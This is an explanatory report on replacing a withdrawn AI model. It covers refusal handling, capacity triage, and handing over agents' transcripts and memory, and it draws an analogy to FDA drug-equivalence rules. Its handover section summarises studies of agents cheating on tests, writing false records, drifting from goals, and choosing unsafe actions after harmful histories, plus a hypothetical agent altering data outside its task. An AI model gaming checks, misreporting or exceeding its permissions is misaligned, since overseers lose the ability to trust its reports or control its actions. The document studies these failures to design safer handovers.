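Software can also treat a refusal as a success. Anthropic sends refusals with HTTP status 200, the web's code for a request that worked, and marks a refused item in a batch of requests as "succeeded". Monitoring that counts errors will miss these refusals. For example, a refund agent might ask a model to list any objections to a payment. If the model refuses, the list comes back empty, and code that doesn't check for refusals will treat the empty list as no objections and issue the payment.

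The same mistake can spoil the tests a customer uses to choose a substitute. UK AISI warns that Inspect usually scores a refusal as zero, which looks the same as a real failure at the task, so Inspect has an option to stop with an error instead. For live systems, Anthropic recommends counting refusals and successful fallbacks separately and raising an alarm when the two counts diverge.

### The Opus 4.8 errors of June 2026

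Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute for Fable 5, but it had repeated errors in the days after the suspension. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records the first incident, minutes after Fable 5 became unavailable. The longest began on June 16, when Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports an error rate of around 10% on all Sonnet and Opus models, and then a similar rate on Opus 4.8 alone. Anthropic's *Opus 4.8 errors* (2026) and Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describe two shorter incidents that afternoon. Anthropic posted three more reports on June 17, all titled *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8*.

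| Date | Time (ET) | Models affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | 10:03–10:11pm* | Opus 4.8 | IsDown |
| June 15 | from 2:20am* | Opus 4.8 | IsDown |
| June 16 | 1:23–2:00pm | All Sonnet and Opus models | Anthropic |
| June 16 | 2:00–3:20pm | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic |
| June 16 | 3:41–3:53pm | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic |
| June 16 | 4:45–4:58pm | Opus 4.8 | Pingoru |
| June 16 | from 8:47pm* | Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 | IsDown |
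| June 17 | 12:59–1:41am | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic |
| June 17 | 4:24–6:03am* | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic |
| June 17 | 11:34am–12:28pm* | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic |

*Times of the status notices, which may differ from the times of the errors.

Nobody has shown that customers arriving from Fable 5 caused any of these errors, and Anthropic gave no cause in the reports. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026), written after another incident on June 23, found no published analysis of what had gone wrong that day.

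The timing at most suggests that displaced customers caused problems for Opus 4.8. IsDown lists six incidents with Opus 4.8 in the title during the two weeks before the suspension, and there were at least eight in the five days after it. The rate clearly rose, but Opus 4.8 was evidently having trouble already. No incidents appeared on the Saturday or Sunday after the suspension, which could mean that displaced customers were not the cause, or only that fewer people work at weekends.

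Anthropic's retirement of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on Monday, June 15, may also have added demand. Claude Marketplaces (2026) lists the recommended successors as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, the two models that had errors together on Tuesday evening. Until Anthropic publishes the cause of the errors, this too can only be treated as a coincidence of dates.

The error rate is useful for planning, whatever its cause. If one call in ten fails independently, an agent that makes 20 calls without retrying has only a 12% chance of completing them all (0.9^20). A few well-spaced retries would prevent most of these failed runs, if the substitute has enough capacity to handle the extra calls.

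### When the substitute is too small

Providers limit how many requests each customer can send to a model. Suppose a company was sending 400 requests a minute to the withdrawn model. Its limit on the substitute is 300 a minute, and other work already uses 120. That leaves room for 180, or 45% of the displaced requests.

The real figure may be lower. If one attempt in ten fails and failed attempts count towards the limit, 300 attempts produce 270 replies. Existing work uses 120 of these, leaving 150, or 37.5% of the displaced requests. Limits on the amount of text per minute may reduce this share further if the displaced requests are long.

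Before allocating this capacity, the company should remove requests that the substitute should not handle, such as irreversible actions that no one reviews. It can then rank the rest by how much harm an hour's delay would do, and whether a person or ordinary software could do the work. If it served requests in order of arrival, which would be simpler, a large batch of weekly reports could block customers with urgent problems. The figures below are invented and assume that all 400 requests are suitable for the substitute.

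| Rank | Work | Requests per minute | Served now | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone could lose money or come to harm within the hour | 40 | 40 | None left |
| 2 | Customers waiting in a live chat | 90 | 90 | None left |
| 3 | Work due today | 70 | 20 | Hold, and serve as space appears |
| 4 | Reports with no near deadline | 150 | 0 | Hold until the evening |
| 5 | Tests and experiments | 50 | 0 | Return an error |

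The company in this example queues 200 requests a minute, so after an hour it has a backlog of 12,000 requests. The substitute would need about 44 minutes to clear them even if it handled nothing else. If the model will be gone for days, the company needs a higher limit, a second substitute or less work. According to Claude Code's documentation, Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model, so a different model from the same provider may have room when the first choice is full.

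The company should hold the excess requests in its own queue instead of repeatedly sending them to the substitute. If it sent them straight through, most of the 250 unserved requests would get a rate-limit error, and retrying each one ten times would add 2,500 attempts for every minute of traffic. Limited capacity also affects Anthropic's fallback feature. If the fallback model is full when a classifier blocks a request, the API skips it and returns the original refusal, with the name of a model to try directly.

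Running the substitute at its limit is risky even if every request gets through. Abbas and colleagues point out that an overloaded system may shorten the text it gives the model or switch off the program that checks its answers. Spare capacity is therefore needed for safety, and a company that expects to depend on a fallback should arrange it in advance.

### A routing table for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent can search the returns policy, look up orders, write notes and replies, and pay customers back. The shop has tested a substitute model on conversation but not on refund decisions.

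The shop can control which tools it offers a model, but it can't know in advance which tool the model will call, so it can't route "refund requests" to staff and everything else to the substitute. When the original model is withdrawn, the software instead removes the payment tool and gives the substitute one that queues the case for staff. The substitute then can't issue a refund, even if a customer persuades it to try. The software also records which model handled each step, and tells customers that a different assistant is answering and that refunds may take longer.

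| Tool or situation | What it can change | Action while the original model is gone | If the substitute fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the returns policy | Nothing | Serve from the substitute | Show the policy page |
| Look up an order | Nothing, but it reveals personal data | Serve from the substitute if the shop has approved it for customer data | Staff look up the order |
| Add a note to the case | Reversible | Serve from the substitute and label the note with the model's name | Hold the note for up to a day, then ask staff to write it |
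| Draft a reply | Nothing until someone sends it | The substitute drafts, and a person checks and sends | Send a standard acknowledgement |
| Issue a refund | Money, which is hard to recover | Hold for a person; code checks the order, the amount and whether the shop has already paid | Staff process refunds by hand, oldest first |
| Refund sent but not confirmed | Money the shop may already have paid | Do not send it again; check the payment system's record | Staff contact the payment company |
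| Weekly report on refunds | Nothing | Hold until there is spare capacity | Return an error and skip that week |

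## Handing over agents' unfinished work and saved memory

When a provider withdraws a model that runs an agent, the substitute may receive its first request in the middle of a job. The agent may already have edited 30 files, started a test and told a colleague that the fix will be ready by noon. The substitute has to continue from there, although another model made the plan.

### What the substitute receives

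The agent's software keeps the record of the current task and sends the relevant parts to the model with each request. The record is not stored in the model's weights, so most of it remains after the model is withdrawn.

| What the substitute inherits | How it can cause trouble |
|---|---|
| The transcript of requests, replies and tool calls | It contains the old model's mistakes and habits as well as the facts |
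| Tool results | A price, file or booking may have changed since the agent looked |
| Half-made changes | Files or databases may be in a state that nobody meant to last |
| Saved notes and standing instructions | A different model may follow them less closely |
| Permissions | Passwords and approvals still work, although someone granted them for the old model's plan |

In *Handoff Debt* (2026), KC and Budathoki use the title phrase for the extra work that a poor record causes. A coding agent that takes over with too little information may repeat tests, reread files, undo earlier progress or misjudge what its predecessor was trying to do.

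### What the switch can remove

Many models reason at length before they answer. Anthropic returns this reasoning to customers in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer's software sends back with the next request so that the model can build on it. The customer can't copy the reasoning into a note for another model because it is encrypted.

Only some Claude models can read each other's thinking blocks. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Opus 4.8 reads blocks only from a group of models that does not include Fable 5. An agent that moves from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 therefore loses all of Fable 5's reasoning. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a similar loss when a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 to any other model.

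The request still succeeds, but the API drops the blocks that the new model can't read and lists them in a field called `input_transformations`. An owner who does not check that field may not realise that the new model is working without the reasons for earlier decisions. Changing cloud platforms can have the same effect even if the model stays the same, because blocks from several recent models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one.

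Anthropic advises customers to keep sending the whole conversation, since the original model can read its own thinking blocks again if it returns. Customers should put new information in a message at the end, because on some models changing an earlier message makes the request fail. If they must remove a password or a planted instruction from the history, they should also remove every thinking block that came after it.

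There are further rules for a reply that a safety classifier interrupts partway through. Anthropic tells customers what to send back on the next turn after a fallback model has taken over:

| Part of the reply | Keep or drop |
|---|---|
| Text | Keep |
| The marker showing where the models changed | Keep, in the same place |
| Reasoning from before the change | Drop |
| A call to one of the customer's own tools from before the change | Drop |
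| A call to a tool on Anthropic's servers from before the change | Keep if it has a result, otherwise drop |
| Anything after the last change | Keep |

The fallback model receives only the text of an unfinished reply, or none of it if the customer receives each reply whole instead of as the model writes it.

Dropping an unfinished tool call from the conversation stops the substitute model from treating the call as successful. However, if the customer's software ran the call as soon as it arrived, the action has already happened and the conversation has no record of it. The software therefore needs to keep a separate log of actions. It will also need that log in a suspension, when it has to switch models itself and work out which calls never got an answer.

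### Full history, summary or fresh start

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is best to give a substitute model as much history as possible. It used coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check each repair. One model began each task and another from the same company took over partway through. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

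The second model always inherited the edited files. It also received either the full transcript, a summary written by one of the two models, or only a message that a previous agent had worked on the task. The experiment covered both directions and seven switch points in 58,000 runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| What the second model received | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
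|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Summary by the second model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| No transcript | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| *Weaker model alone* | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| *Stronger model alone* | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

The stronger models did better without the weaker model's transcript, by 12 points in Sol's case, while the weaker models did worse without the stronger model's. The single-model results differ between columns because each comparison includes only tasks still unfinished at the switch.

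For the Claude pair, it was better to discard Haiku's work and restart with Opus than to give Opus the full transcript. Ganz and colleagues calculated from separate runs of each model that restarting would have solved more tasks and cost $0.90 per task, including the wasted work, against $1.61 for continuing. Restarting was harmless here because the agent had changed only files in a test environment. An agent that has already sent emails or charged customers can't undo those actions so easily.

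The pattern also depends on the kind of task. On tasks where users revealed their requirements gradually, switching to the stronger Claude model with the full transcript closed 86% of the quality gap between the two models, compared with 47% on the coding tasks.

A log file is a compromise between the full transcript and none. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, stored the first agent's commands and their results in a file that the second model could search when it needed to. They switched models at 30% and 75% of the length of the first model's normal run. The weaker model was Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a powerful desktop computer. These are the percentages solved on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks:

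| Switch | 30%, transcript | 30%, log file | 75%, transcript | 75%, log file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 to Qwen | 69.9 | 56.6 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Qwen | 54.9 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 67.3 |
| Qwen to Kimi K3 | 47.8 | 62.0 | 37.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen to GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5 | 70.8 | 58.4 | 67.3 |

Kimi K3 usually did better when it could consult Qwen's work without having all of it in its context. When Qwen took over at the early switch, it gained a lot from Kimi's full transcript but not from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Li and colleagues suggest this is partly because Sol's full reasoning is hidden, which leaves less in the transcript to learn from. Many hosted models have hidden reasoning, so a searchable log may often help a weaker substitute about as much as a full transcript.

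Qwen solved only 29.2% of these tasks by itself, so even the first third of Kimi's work helped it greatly. On some tasks, Qwen failed after one switch but succeeded after a slightly later one. By the later switch, Kimi had usually produced a working draft or another substantial piece of the task, learned something from running or inspecting it, and narrowed down what was left to do. Staff can't delay a recall until then, but these signs can help them decide which interrupted tasks are worth continuing.

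### Habits and faults in the history

A substitute model can also pick up habits from the transcript it inherits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of linked tasks, such as buying six compatible products on one budget, and changed the model partway through. On the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B used words such as "check" or "verify" in 32% of its reasoning steps when it had its own history, compared with 25% for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. When the larger model inherited the smaller model's history, its rate fell to almost exactly that of the smaller model.

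Counting words is a crude measure of checking, and a seven-point fall is modest, but the fall still matters for safety because an agent that checks less will miss more of its predecessor's errors. When the larger model received a summary instead, its output mentioned checking more often than it did with the model's own history.

But summaries helped only when the larger model took over from the smaller one. Across three types of task, the larger model completed 29.9% of the remaining work with a summary and 23.7% with the full history. The smaller model, taking over from the larger, completed 14.7% with a summary and 28.6% with the full history. These results agree with those for coding agents. Choi and colleagues could not include Claude, GPT or Gemini as agents because those models do not expose their raw reasoning.

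A substitute can also continue more serious faults. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated stock market to maximise profit, then pressed them to favour companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini gradually abandoned that goal of maximising profit, while newer models kept to it for 30 steps. But when some of those newer models, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, took over from GPT-4o-mini with its transcript, they drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Results from a simulated hospital emergency room suggested that the effect varies a good deal with the setting.

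*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. In some of its tasks, a model took over a session in which a weaker model had cheated on a programming test or written a false record. To pass, the new model had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it. Five leading models passed 81% of these takeovers on average, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Their takeover pass rates ranged from 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for Gemini 4 Argon.

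The five models failed 56 of 165 takeovers of coding tasks. In 44 of these failures the cheat was still in the final code, in many cases even though the model had detected it. In a small follow-up test, the new model received a list of the exact changes its predecessor had made. An altered test file then survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, but code written to satisfy a faulty test survived in 16 of 24, down from 22. Listing the changes takes little effort and is worth doing, but someone still has to review the inherited work.

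Telling a substitute model to carry on as before can make it much more likely to act unsafely if the earlier actions were harmful. In *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026), 17 models read 100 short scenarios, each with three harmful past actions, and chose the next step from two safe and two unsafe options. Under a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe option, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so 76% of the time. When Rodríguez Salgado added one sentence requiring the model to stay consistent with the history, the first three models chose an unsafe option in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The same sentence had little effect when the past actions were harmless, with no model choosing an unsafe option more than 8% of the time.

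The models chose from a list of options, mostly with their reasoning switched off, so real agents may behave differently. But the risk is easy to avoid if the handover message restates the task and its rules and does not ask the substitute to follow its predecessor's approach.

### Saved instructions and promises

An owner may hope that an agent's saved notes will make the new model behave like the old one. Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested this in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), using three models with public weights (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Each model received the same description of its role and the same "memories" of three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. It made workplace decisions in 12 regulated fields and was then pressed to change its answers. The 5,760 runs included some without the notes.

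With the notes, Gemma chose a permitted option after the pressure 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. Gemma's leads over GLM (3.3 points) and DeepSeek (2.5 points) were statistically significant, though the second only barely, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. GLM and DeepSeek did not clearly differ. A gap of 3.3 points means about 33 more violations per 1,000 such decisions, which would matter to a bank or a clinic.

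The notes themselves raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. It also did not clearly help to tell an agent that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not. Before each scenario, every model promised strong compliance in every run, so a substitute's promise to follow the rules is almost no evidence that it will.

### Choosing what to pass on in a recall

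If the aim is to finish the work, the evidence mostly favours giving a weaker substitute the full transcript and a stronger one less of it. In an emergency the substitute will often be weaker, as Opus 4.8 was when it replaced Fable 5.

None of these experiments tested handing over work from a model recalled for dangerous behaviour. If the model was deleting files or cheating on tests, its transcript may contain many examples of that behaviour. The findings on inherited misconduct suggest that some substitutes would continue it, so the handover should depend more on why the model was withdrawn than on the models' relative strength.

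| Reason for withdrawal | Substitute | What to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| A legal order, or attackers misusing the model | Weaker | The full transcript, or a searchable log if the old model's reasoning is hidden |
| A legal order, or attackers misusing the model | Stronger | A factual summary or log; start again if staff can undo everything the agent did |
| The model's own behaviour | Either | The original task and a description of the current state that staff have checked |

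In the last case, investigators should keep the transcript even though the substitute does not see it. The substitute will probably complete fewer tasks, particularly if it is weaker, but that is acceptable when the alternative is to copy the fault.

After an immediate shutdown, the withdrawn model can't write a summary. Ganz and colleagues found that summaries by the second model worked slightly less well than summaries by the first for the Claude pair, and almost equally well for the GPT pair. Software that runs long tasks should therefore ask the agent to save a short summary at regular intervals.

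None of the four studies measured how often a substitute repeats a payment, deletes data or uses a permission meant for another agent's plan. Ganz, Li and Choi mainly measured success, cost and habits. A coding benchmark counts a task as solved if the tests pass, even if the agent has changed something the tests do not cover. Kang's agents broke rules by choosing an option from a list, but had no tools to carry it out. Until someone measures how often these errors happen, customers should assume they are possible and design the handover to catch them.

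### A handover procedure

1. **Stop new tasks.** Turn off schedules and queues, including those that start smaller helper agents.
2. **Finish or freeze running tasks.** If there is a bridging period and the agent's actions are not the hazard, let short tasks finish. For the rest, cut off the agent's tools, save its transcript and files, and stop any scripts it started, since these can keep running without the model.
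3. **List unconfirmed actions.** Compare the agent's log with the database, mailbox or payment system, and mark each action as done, not done or unknown. Don't rely on the transcript alone.
4. **Choose what to pass on.** Use the table above, and add a list of the changes the old agent made.
5. **Renew permissions and approvals.** Cancel the old agent's passwords and give the substitute only the access it needs for the remaining work. Show the current state to whoever approved a risky step, and ask them to approve it again.
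6. **Resume in small steps.** Let the substitute read and propose before it acts. Check the proposal against the list from step 3, then allow one reversible action and inspect the result before allowing more.

An action marked "unknown" should stay on hold until someone has confirmed whether it was carried out, because a substitute that guesses may either repeat the action or skip it.

### A database change stopped halfway

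Suppose an online shop stores the prices of 100,000 past orders in dollars and wants them in cents. Its coding agent has backed up the table and is multiplying the prices by 100, in batches of 1,000 orders, when the government forces the provider to withdraw the model. The transcript shows that 40 batches succeeded and that the agent sent the command for batch 41, but it contains no reply.

Running a batch twice would turn a $19.99 order into 199,900 cents, or $1,999. The shop's refund system reads the same table, so the engineer on duty pauses refunds as well as the agent's schedule. She also blocks the agent's access to the database and makes sure no script is still processing batches.

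She then compares the table with the backup and finds that the database did complete batch 41. If the substitute had relied on the transcript, it might have run that batch again. She also finds that 120 of the first 41,000 prices have not changed. All of them belong to gift-card orders, which the agent's commands skip without explanation. She checks these orders and finds that their prices were already in cents. The explanation was presumably in the old model's reasoning, which the substitute can't read. A substitute that treated the exception as a mistake might have removed it and multiplied those prices by 100.

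The other 40,880 prices are exactly 100 times their old values, so she decides to continue rather than restore the backup. She gives the substitute the full transcript because it is a weaker model and the withdrawal had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. She adds a note at the end that batches 1 to 41 are complete, gift-card orders are already in cents, and the next batch is 42.

A manager had told the old agent that it could delete the backup when it finished. The engineer cancels that approval and gives the substitute a login that can update prices but can't delete tables. She reads the substitute's proposed command for batch 42, lets it run and compares the results with the backup. The substitute then handles the remaining 58 batches, while ordinary code checks each one and stops the job if a price is wrong. The engineer resumes refunds once the whole table and the code that reads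 it use cents.

She would act differently if the provider had recalled the model for altering data outside its assigned task. She would not trust the backup, because the agent made it, and would restore the prices from the shop's own nightly copy. She would give the substitute the original request and the rule about gift cards, but not the transcript. Before letting it start, she would search the rest of the database for other changes the old agent had made.

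## When one drug may replace another, and what carries over to models

The engineer in that example had to judge for herself how far to trust the substitute. An American pharmacist who replaces a brand-name tablet with a generic seldom has to, because the FDA publishes a list of products that can be substituted for each other. The list, *Approved Drug Products With Therapeutic Equivalence Evaluations*, is usually called the Orange Book.

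FDA's *Orange Book Preface* traces the list to the late 1970s, when states were passing laws to encourage cheaper substitutes. Too many states asked the agency for help for it to serve each one separately, so it published a single list in 1980. The list is advisory, and state law determines what a pharmacist may substitute.

### Three conditions and a code

Two approved drugs are therapeutically equivalent if they meet three conditions:

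- **Same ingredient and form.** They contain the same amount of the same active ingredient, in the same dosage form, and patients take them by the same route. Colour, shape and preservatives can differ, but a different salt of the same drug counts as a different ingredient.
- **Bioequivalence.** The body absorbs the active ingredient from both at about the same rate and to about the same extent.
- **Same expected effect and safety.** The FDA expects both to work equally well and equally safely when patients use them as the label directs.

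The FDA summarises its conclusion in a code. The first letter is A for products it considers equivalent and B for those it does not. These are the codes that matter most here:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AA | Equivalent, with no known or suspected bioequivalence problem |
| AB | Equivalent, because studies have resolved an actual or possible problem |
| AB1, AB2 and so on | Equivalent only to products with the same number |
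| BX | Too little data to decide, so the FDA presumes the product is not equivalent |
| B* | New information raises a serious question, and the FDA takes no position until it has investigated |

The numbered codes are for cases such as Adalat CC and Procardia XL, two slow-release tablets of the same drug that are not bioequivalent. Each has its own generics, and a pharmacist who looked only at the ingredient could pick the wrong generic.

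On August 24, 2026, the FDA finalized its guidance on these codes, *Evaluation of Therapeutic Equivalence* (2026), which is not legally binding. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Therapeutic equivalence* that it differs little from the 2022 draft. The main addition lets the makers of some modified drugs request a code if their drug differs from the original only in its inactive ingredients. The FDA does not evaluate equivalence for drugs approved entirely on their own studies, because such a drug usually has no pharmaceutical equivalent. Nearly every new AI model would belong in that group.

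### The 80% to 125% rule

In a typical bioequivalence study, 24 to 36 healthy volunteers take one dose of each product at different times. Researchers measure the drug in their blood to find its peak level and the total amount absorbed. For each measure, they divide the generic's result by the brand's and calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation between people and doses. As Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressants brand name or generic* explains, the whole interval must lie between 80% and 125% for both measures, which keeps the chance of passing a generic that is not equivalent to 5% at most. Because 80% is 4/5 and 125% is 5/4, the outcome is the same if the brand's result is divided by the generic's instead.

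A study of mifepristone tablets provides a clear pass. In *Pharmacokinetics and bioequivalence of two formulations of mifepristone tablets*, the peak level from the new product averaged 98.76% of the original's in 40 volunteers. The interval comes from this formula:

exp( ln *R* ± *t* × *s* × √(2/*n*) )

Here *R* is the ratio (0.9876), *n* is the number of volunteers, *s* is the variation within one person on a logarithmic scale (0.324), and *t* is a statistical constant for a study of this size (1.686). The margin is 1.686 × 0.324 × √(2/40) = 0.122, and ln 0.9876 is −0.012. The interval therefore runs from 87.4% to 111.6%, well inside the limits. The total amount absorbed also passed.

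*Pharmacokinetics and Bioequivalence of Two Formulations of Febuxostat 40-Mg and 80-Mg Tablets* compared two 80 mg tablets of the gout drug in 24 volunteers, and the new tablet failed the usual test. Its peak level averaged 91.78% of the reference tablet's, with an interval from 79.48% to 105.99%, whose lower end is about half a percentage point below the 80% limit. The researchers nonetheless declared the tablets equivalent, because they used a wider limit of 70% to 143% for the peak. With twice as many volunteers and the same average and variation, the lower end would have been about 83%, a pass. A failure can therefore mean that the products differ or that the study was too small. The rule treats both cases the same way, so the new product's maker has to supply the evidence.

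Some drugs need tighter limits because a small change in dose can harm the patient or stop the treatment working. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations using immunosuppressants* applies limits of 90% to 111% to tacrolimus, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs. The mifepristone result would fail that test. For such drugs, the FDA recommends giving each volunteer both products more than once and adjusting the limits according to how much absorption of the original varies from dose to dose. Experts disagree about whether the ordinary rule was ever inadequate for these drugs. According to *Paying Physicians to Prescribe Generic Drugs and Follow-On Biologics*, case reports and observational studies suggested that some switches had changed patients' response, but better-controlled studies found no evidence that switching made their disease worse.

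A substitution rule that works for a single switch can fail over several. *Generic orphan drug substitution* describes "biocreep", in which two generics are each accepted as equivalent to the brand but sit at opposite ends of the accepted range. If one delivers 88% of the brand's level and the other 114%, a patient who moves from the second to the first gets 23% less of the drug. Something similar could happen to a company that compares each new AI model only with the one it replaces. Five replacements, each 5% worse at a task than the last, would leave 77% of the original performance (0.95^5).

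### Budeprion XL 300 mg

The FDA approved Budeprion XL 300 mg, a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL, on December 15, 2006. Impax Laboratories made it and Teva sold it. Nobody had tested the 300 mg tablet for bioequivalence. High doses of the drug can cause seizures, so the companies had tested the 150 mg tablet in healthy volunteers. The FDA assumed, as its guidance then allowed, that the result would also hold for the 300 mg tablet.

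The 150 mg tablet had passed narrowly on one measure. The FDA's *Review of Therapeutic Equivalence*, from April 2008, gives its peak level on an empty stomach as 89% of Wellbutrin's, with an interval from 80.3% to 98.2%. The tablet also peaked in two to three hours, compared with five to six for Wellbutrin. The FDA looked at this difference but sets no limit on it.

In the first half of 2007, the FDA received 85 reports of problems after patients switched to Budeprion XL 300 mg, and 78 of them described a loss of antidepressant effect. More than half of those who switched back said they improved. The FDA said in its 2008 review that depression often returns during treatment. If 5% to 8% of patients relapse in a month, 500 to 800 of every 10,000 who switched would have got worse anyway. Relapse could therefore explain the reports, but this calculation did not establish that the tablet was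 sound. The FDA nevertheless called relapse a "fully satisfactory explanation" and kept the AB code.

The agency also asked the companies to test the 300 mg tablet on patients who had complained. They began a study but ended it in late 2011, saying they could not recruit enough people. The FDA had already decided in 2010 to sponsor its own trial in 24 healthy volunteers. *Teva Withdraws Antidepressant After Bioequivalence Concerns Validated by FDA* (Gaffney, 2012) reports that the FDA said it took two years to find the money, design the study, enrol volunteers and analyse the data.

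Results in August 2012 showed that Budeprion XL 300 mg did not release the drug into the blood at the same rate or to the same extent as Wellbutrin, according to FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013). The agency's announcement gave no figures. A weak source, the unsigned web article *FDA Asks For Voluntary Recall Of Popular Generic Antidepressant* (2024), puts the peak level at 75% of the brand's. If that number is right, even the average was below the lower limit.

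On October 3, 2012, the FDA announced that it had changed the code from AB to BX. It had found that the tablet might not work well enough for some patients, but it had found no new safety problem. Impax had already asked the FDA to withdraw the approval, and the FDA formally did so in March 2013 (FDA's *Impax Laboratories, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release Tablets* (2013)).

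The FDA had approved four other 300 mg generics on the same kind of evidence. It expected only Budeprion to have the fault, but asked the makers of the other four to test them directly. Three passed, but the fourth, from Watson, failed, and the FDA changed its code to BX too. Extrapolating from the lower strength had given the wrong answer for two of the five products.

The cause was hard to find even afterwards. In *Pharmacokinetics and pharmacogenomics of bupropion in three different formulations*, Connarn, Flowers and colleagues (2017) tested whether the larger dose had overwhelmed the body's ability to break the drug down in the gut, and concluded that this was unlikely. Pink Sheet's *FDA Generics Research Forges Ahead After Agency’s Bupropion Mea Culpa* reports that Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, conceded that the agency's cautious approach "did not provide the right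 conclusion" in time.

The current advice is stricter. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) recommends testing the highest strength a company will sell. If that would endanger healthy people, the company can test a lower strength or give the highest one to patients who need the drug. The company must also submit every study of the product, including those that failed.

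### From chat tests to agents

A company that approves a substitute agent because the model did well in chat tests repeats the Budeprion mistake. It tests the model where errors do little harm and assumes the result will hold where they do more. It also has less reason for confidence than the FDA had. Both strengths of Budeprion contained the same drug, whereas a chat test usually ends with text and an agent also acts through tools, so it can fail in ways that never arise in a chat. For example, a model may correctly explain why customer records should not be deleted without a backup, then delete some without one while tidying a database.

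For an agent, the equivalent of the highest strength is the longest task and the widest permissions that the customer intends to allow. Testing the agent at that level on live accounts could be dangerous, as 300 mg was for some volunteers, but the customer can run it with all its tools on a copy of the system.

Complaints about a replacement are hard to assess for models, as they are for drugs. Gaffney (2012), in *Facing Criticism, FDA Rethinking Some Therapeutic Equivalence Standards*, quotes the head of the FDA's generics office on the difficulty of distinguishing a faulty product from the effects of the illness itself: "That's not an easy thing to assess". Language models vary from one run to the next, so a company can easily dismiss complaints about a new model as bad luck. Only a direct comparison with the old model can show whether the new one is worse. Customers can't run the old model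 after a recall, so they need saved examples of its work, or the provider has to make the comparison for them.

### Where the analogy fails

Bioequivalence is a shortcut for showing that two drugs have the same effects. If both deliver the same molecule to the blood at the same rate and in the same amount, doctors can expect the same effects, including rare ones that no study of 24 people could detect. This works only because the active ingredient is identical. Two AI models have different weights, so similar scores on one test are weak evidence that they behave alike elsewhere. No single measurement can show that two models are interchangeable in the way that blood levels can for two drugs.

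The closest AI equivalent of a generic drug is the same pinned model version on another cloud platform. The FDA similarly treats a repackaged drug as equivalent to the original. Switching platforms helps when one has an outage, but not when the model itself is recalled.

Moving to a different model is more like moving to another drug for the same condition. The Orange Book does not cover such switches, and its preface gives the example of two painkillers, meperidine and morphine. The prescriber, who knows the patient, normally makes that decision, as when people moved from valsartan to candesartan during the blood-pressure drug recalls. For a model, the person closest to a prescriber is whoever is responsible for the application and knows what it does. Routing software is more like the pharmacist. A provider that chooses the fallback through a default setting is making the prescriber's decision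 without knowing what the application does, unless the customer has approved that choice in advance.

The FDA treats medicines as equivalent only under the conditions on their labels, and this rule carries over better to AI models. Customers use one model for thousands of purposes, so "model B can replace model A" is too broad to test. A testable claim specifies the task and conditions, such as "model B can replace model A for summarising English insurance claims without tools".

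Drugs that are not equivalent in general can still be interchangeable for one narrow purpose. The Orange Book describes one special case, amino acid injections with different ingredients. They are not therapeutically equivalent, but the FDA notes that those with the same total nitrogen can be expected to work alike if the doctor's only aim is to maintain the patient's nitrogen balance.

### What a list for models would need

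No organisation appears to publish equivalence codes for AI models. Providers recommend replacements for retired models, and Anthropic also lists permitted fallbacks, but neither practice establishes that two models behave alike.

A useful list would name pinned versions rather than aliases. It would record the safeguards and settings in force, the permitted tools, the test date and all results, including failures. The publisher would need to be able to downgrade a code quickly, just as the FDA can change a single product's code from AB to BX before the manufacturer has had a hearing.

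The entries below borrow the FDA's letters for the invented Larch models, and show whether Larch 2 can replace the recalled Larch 3.

| Use | Code for Larch 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies in English, without tools | A | It matched Larch 3 in a direct comparison on this work |
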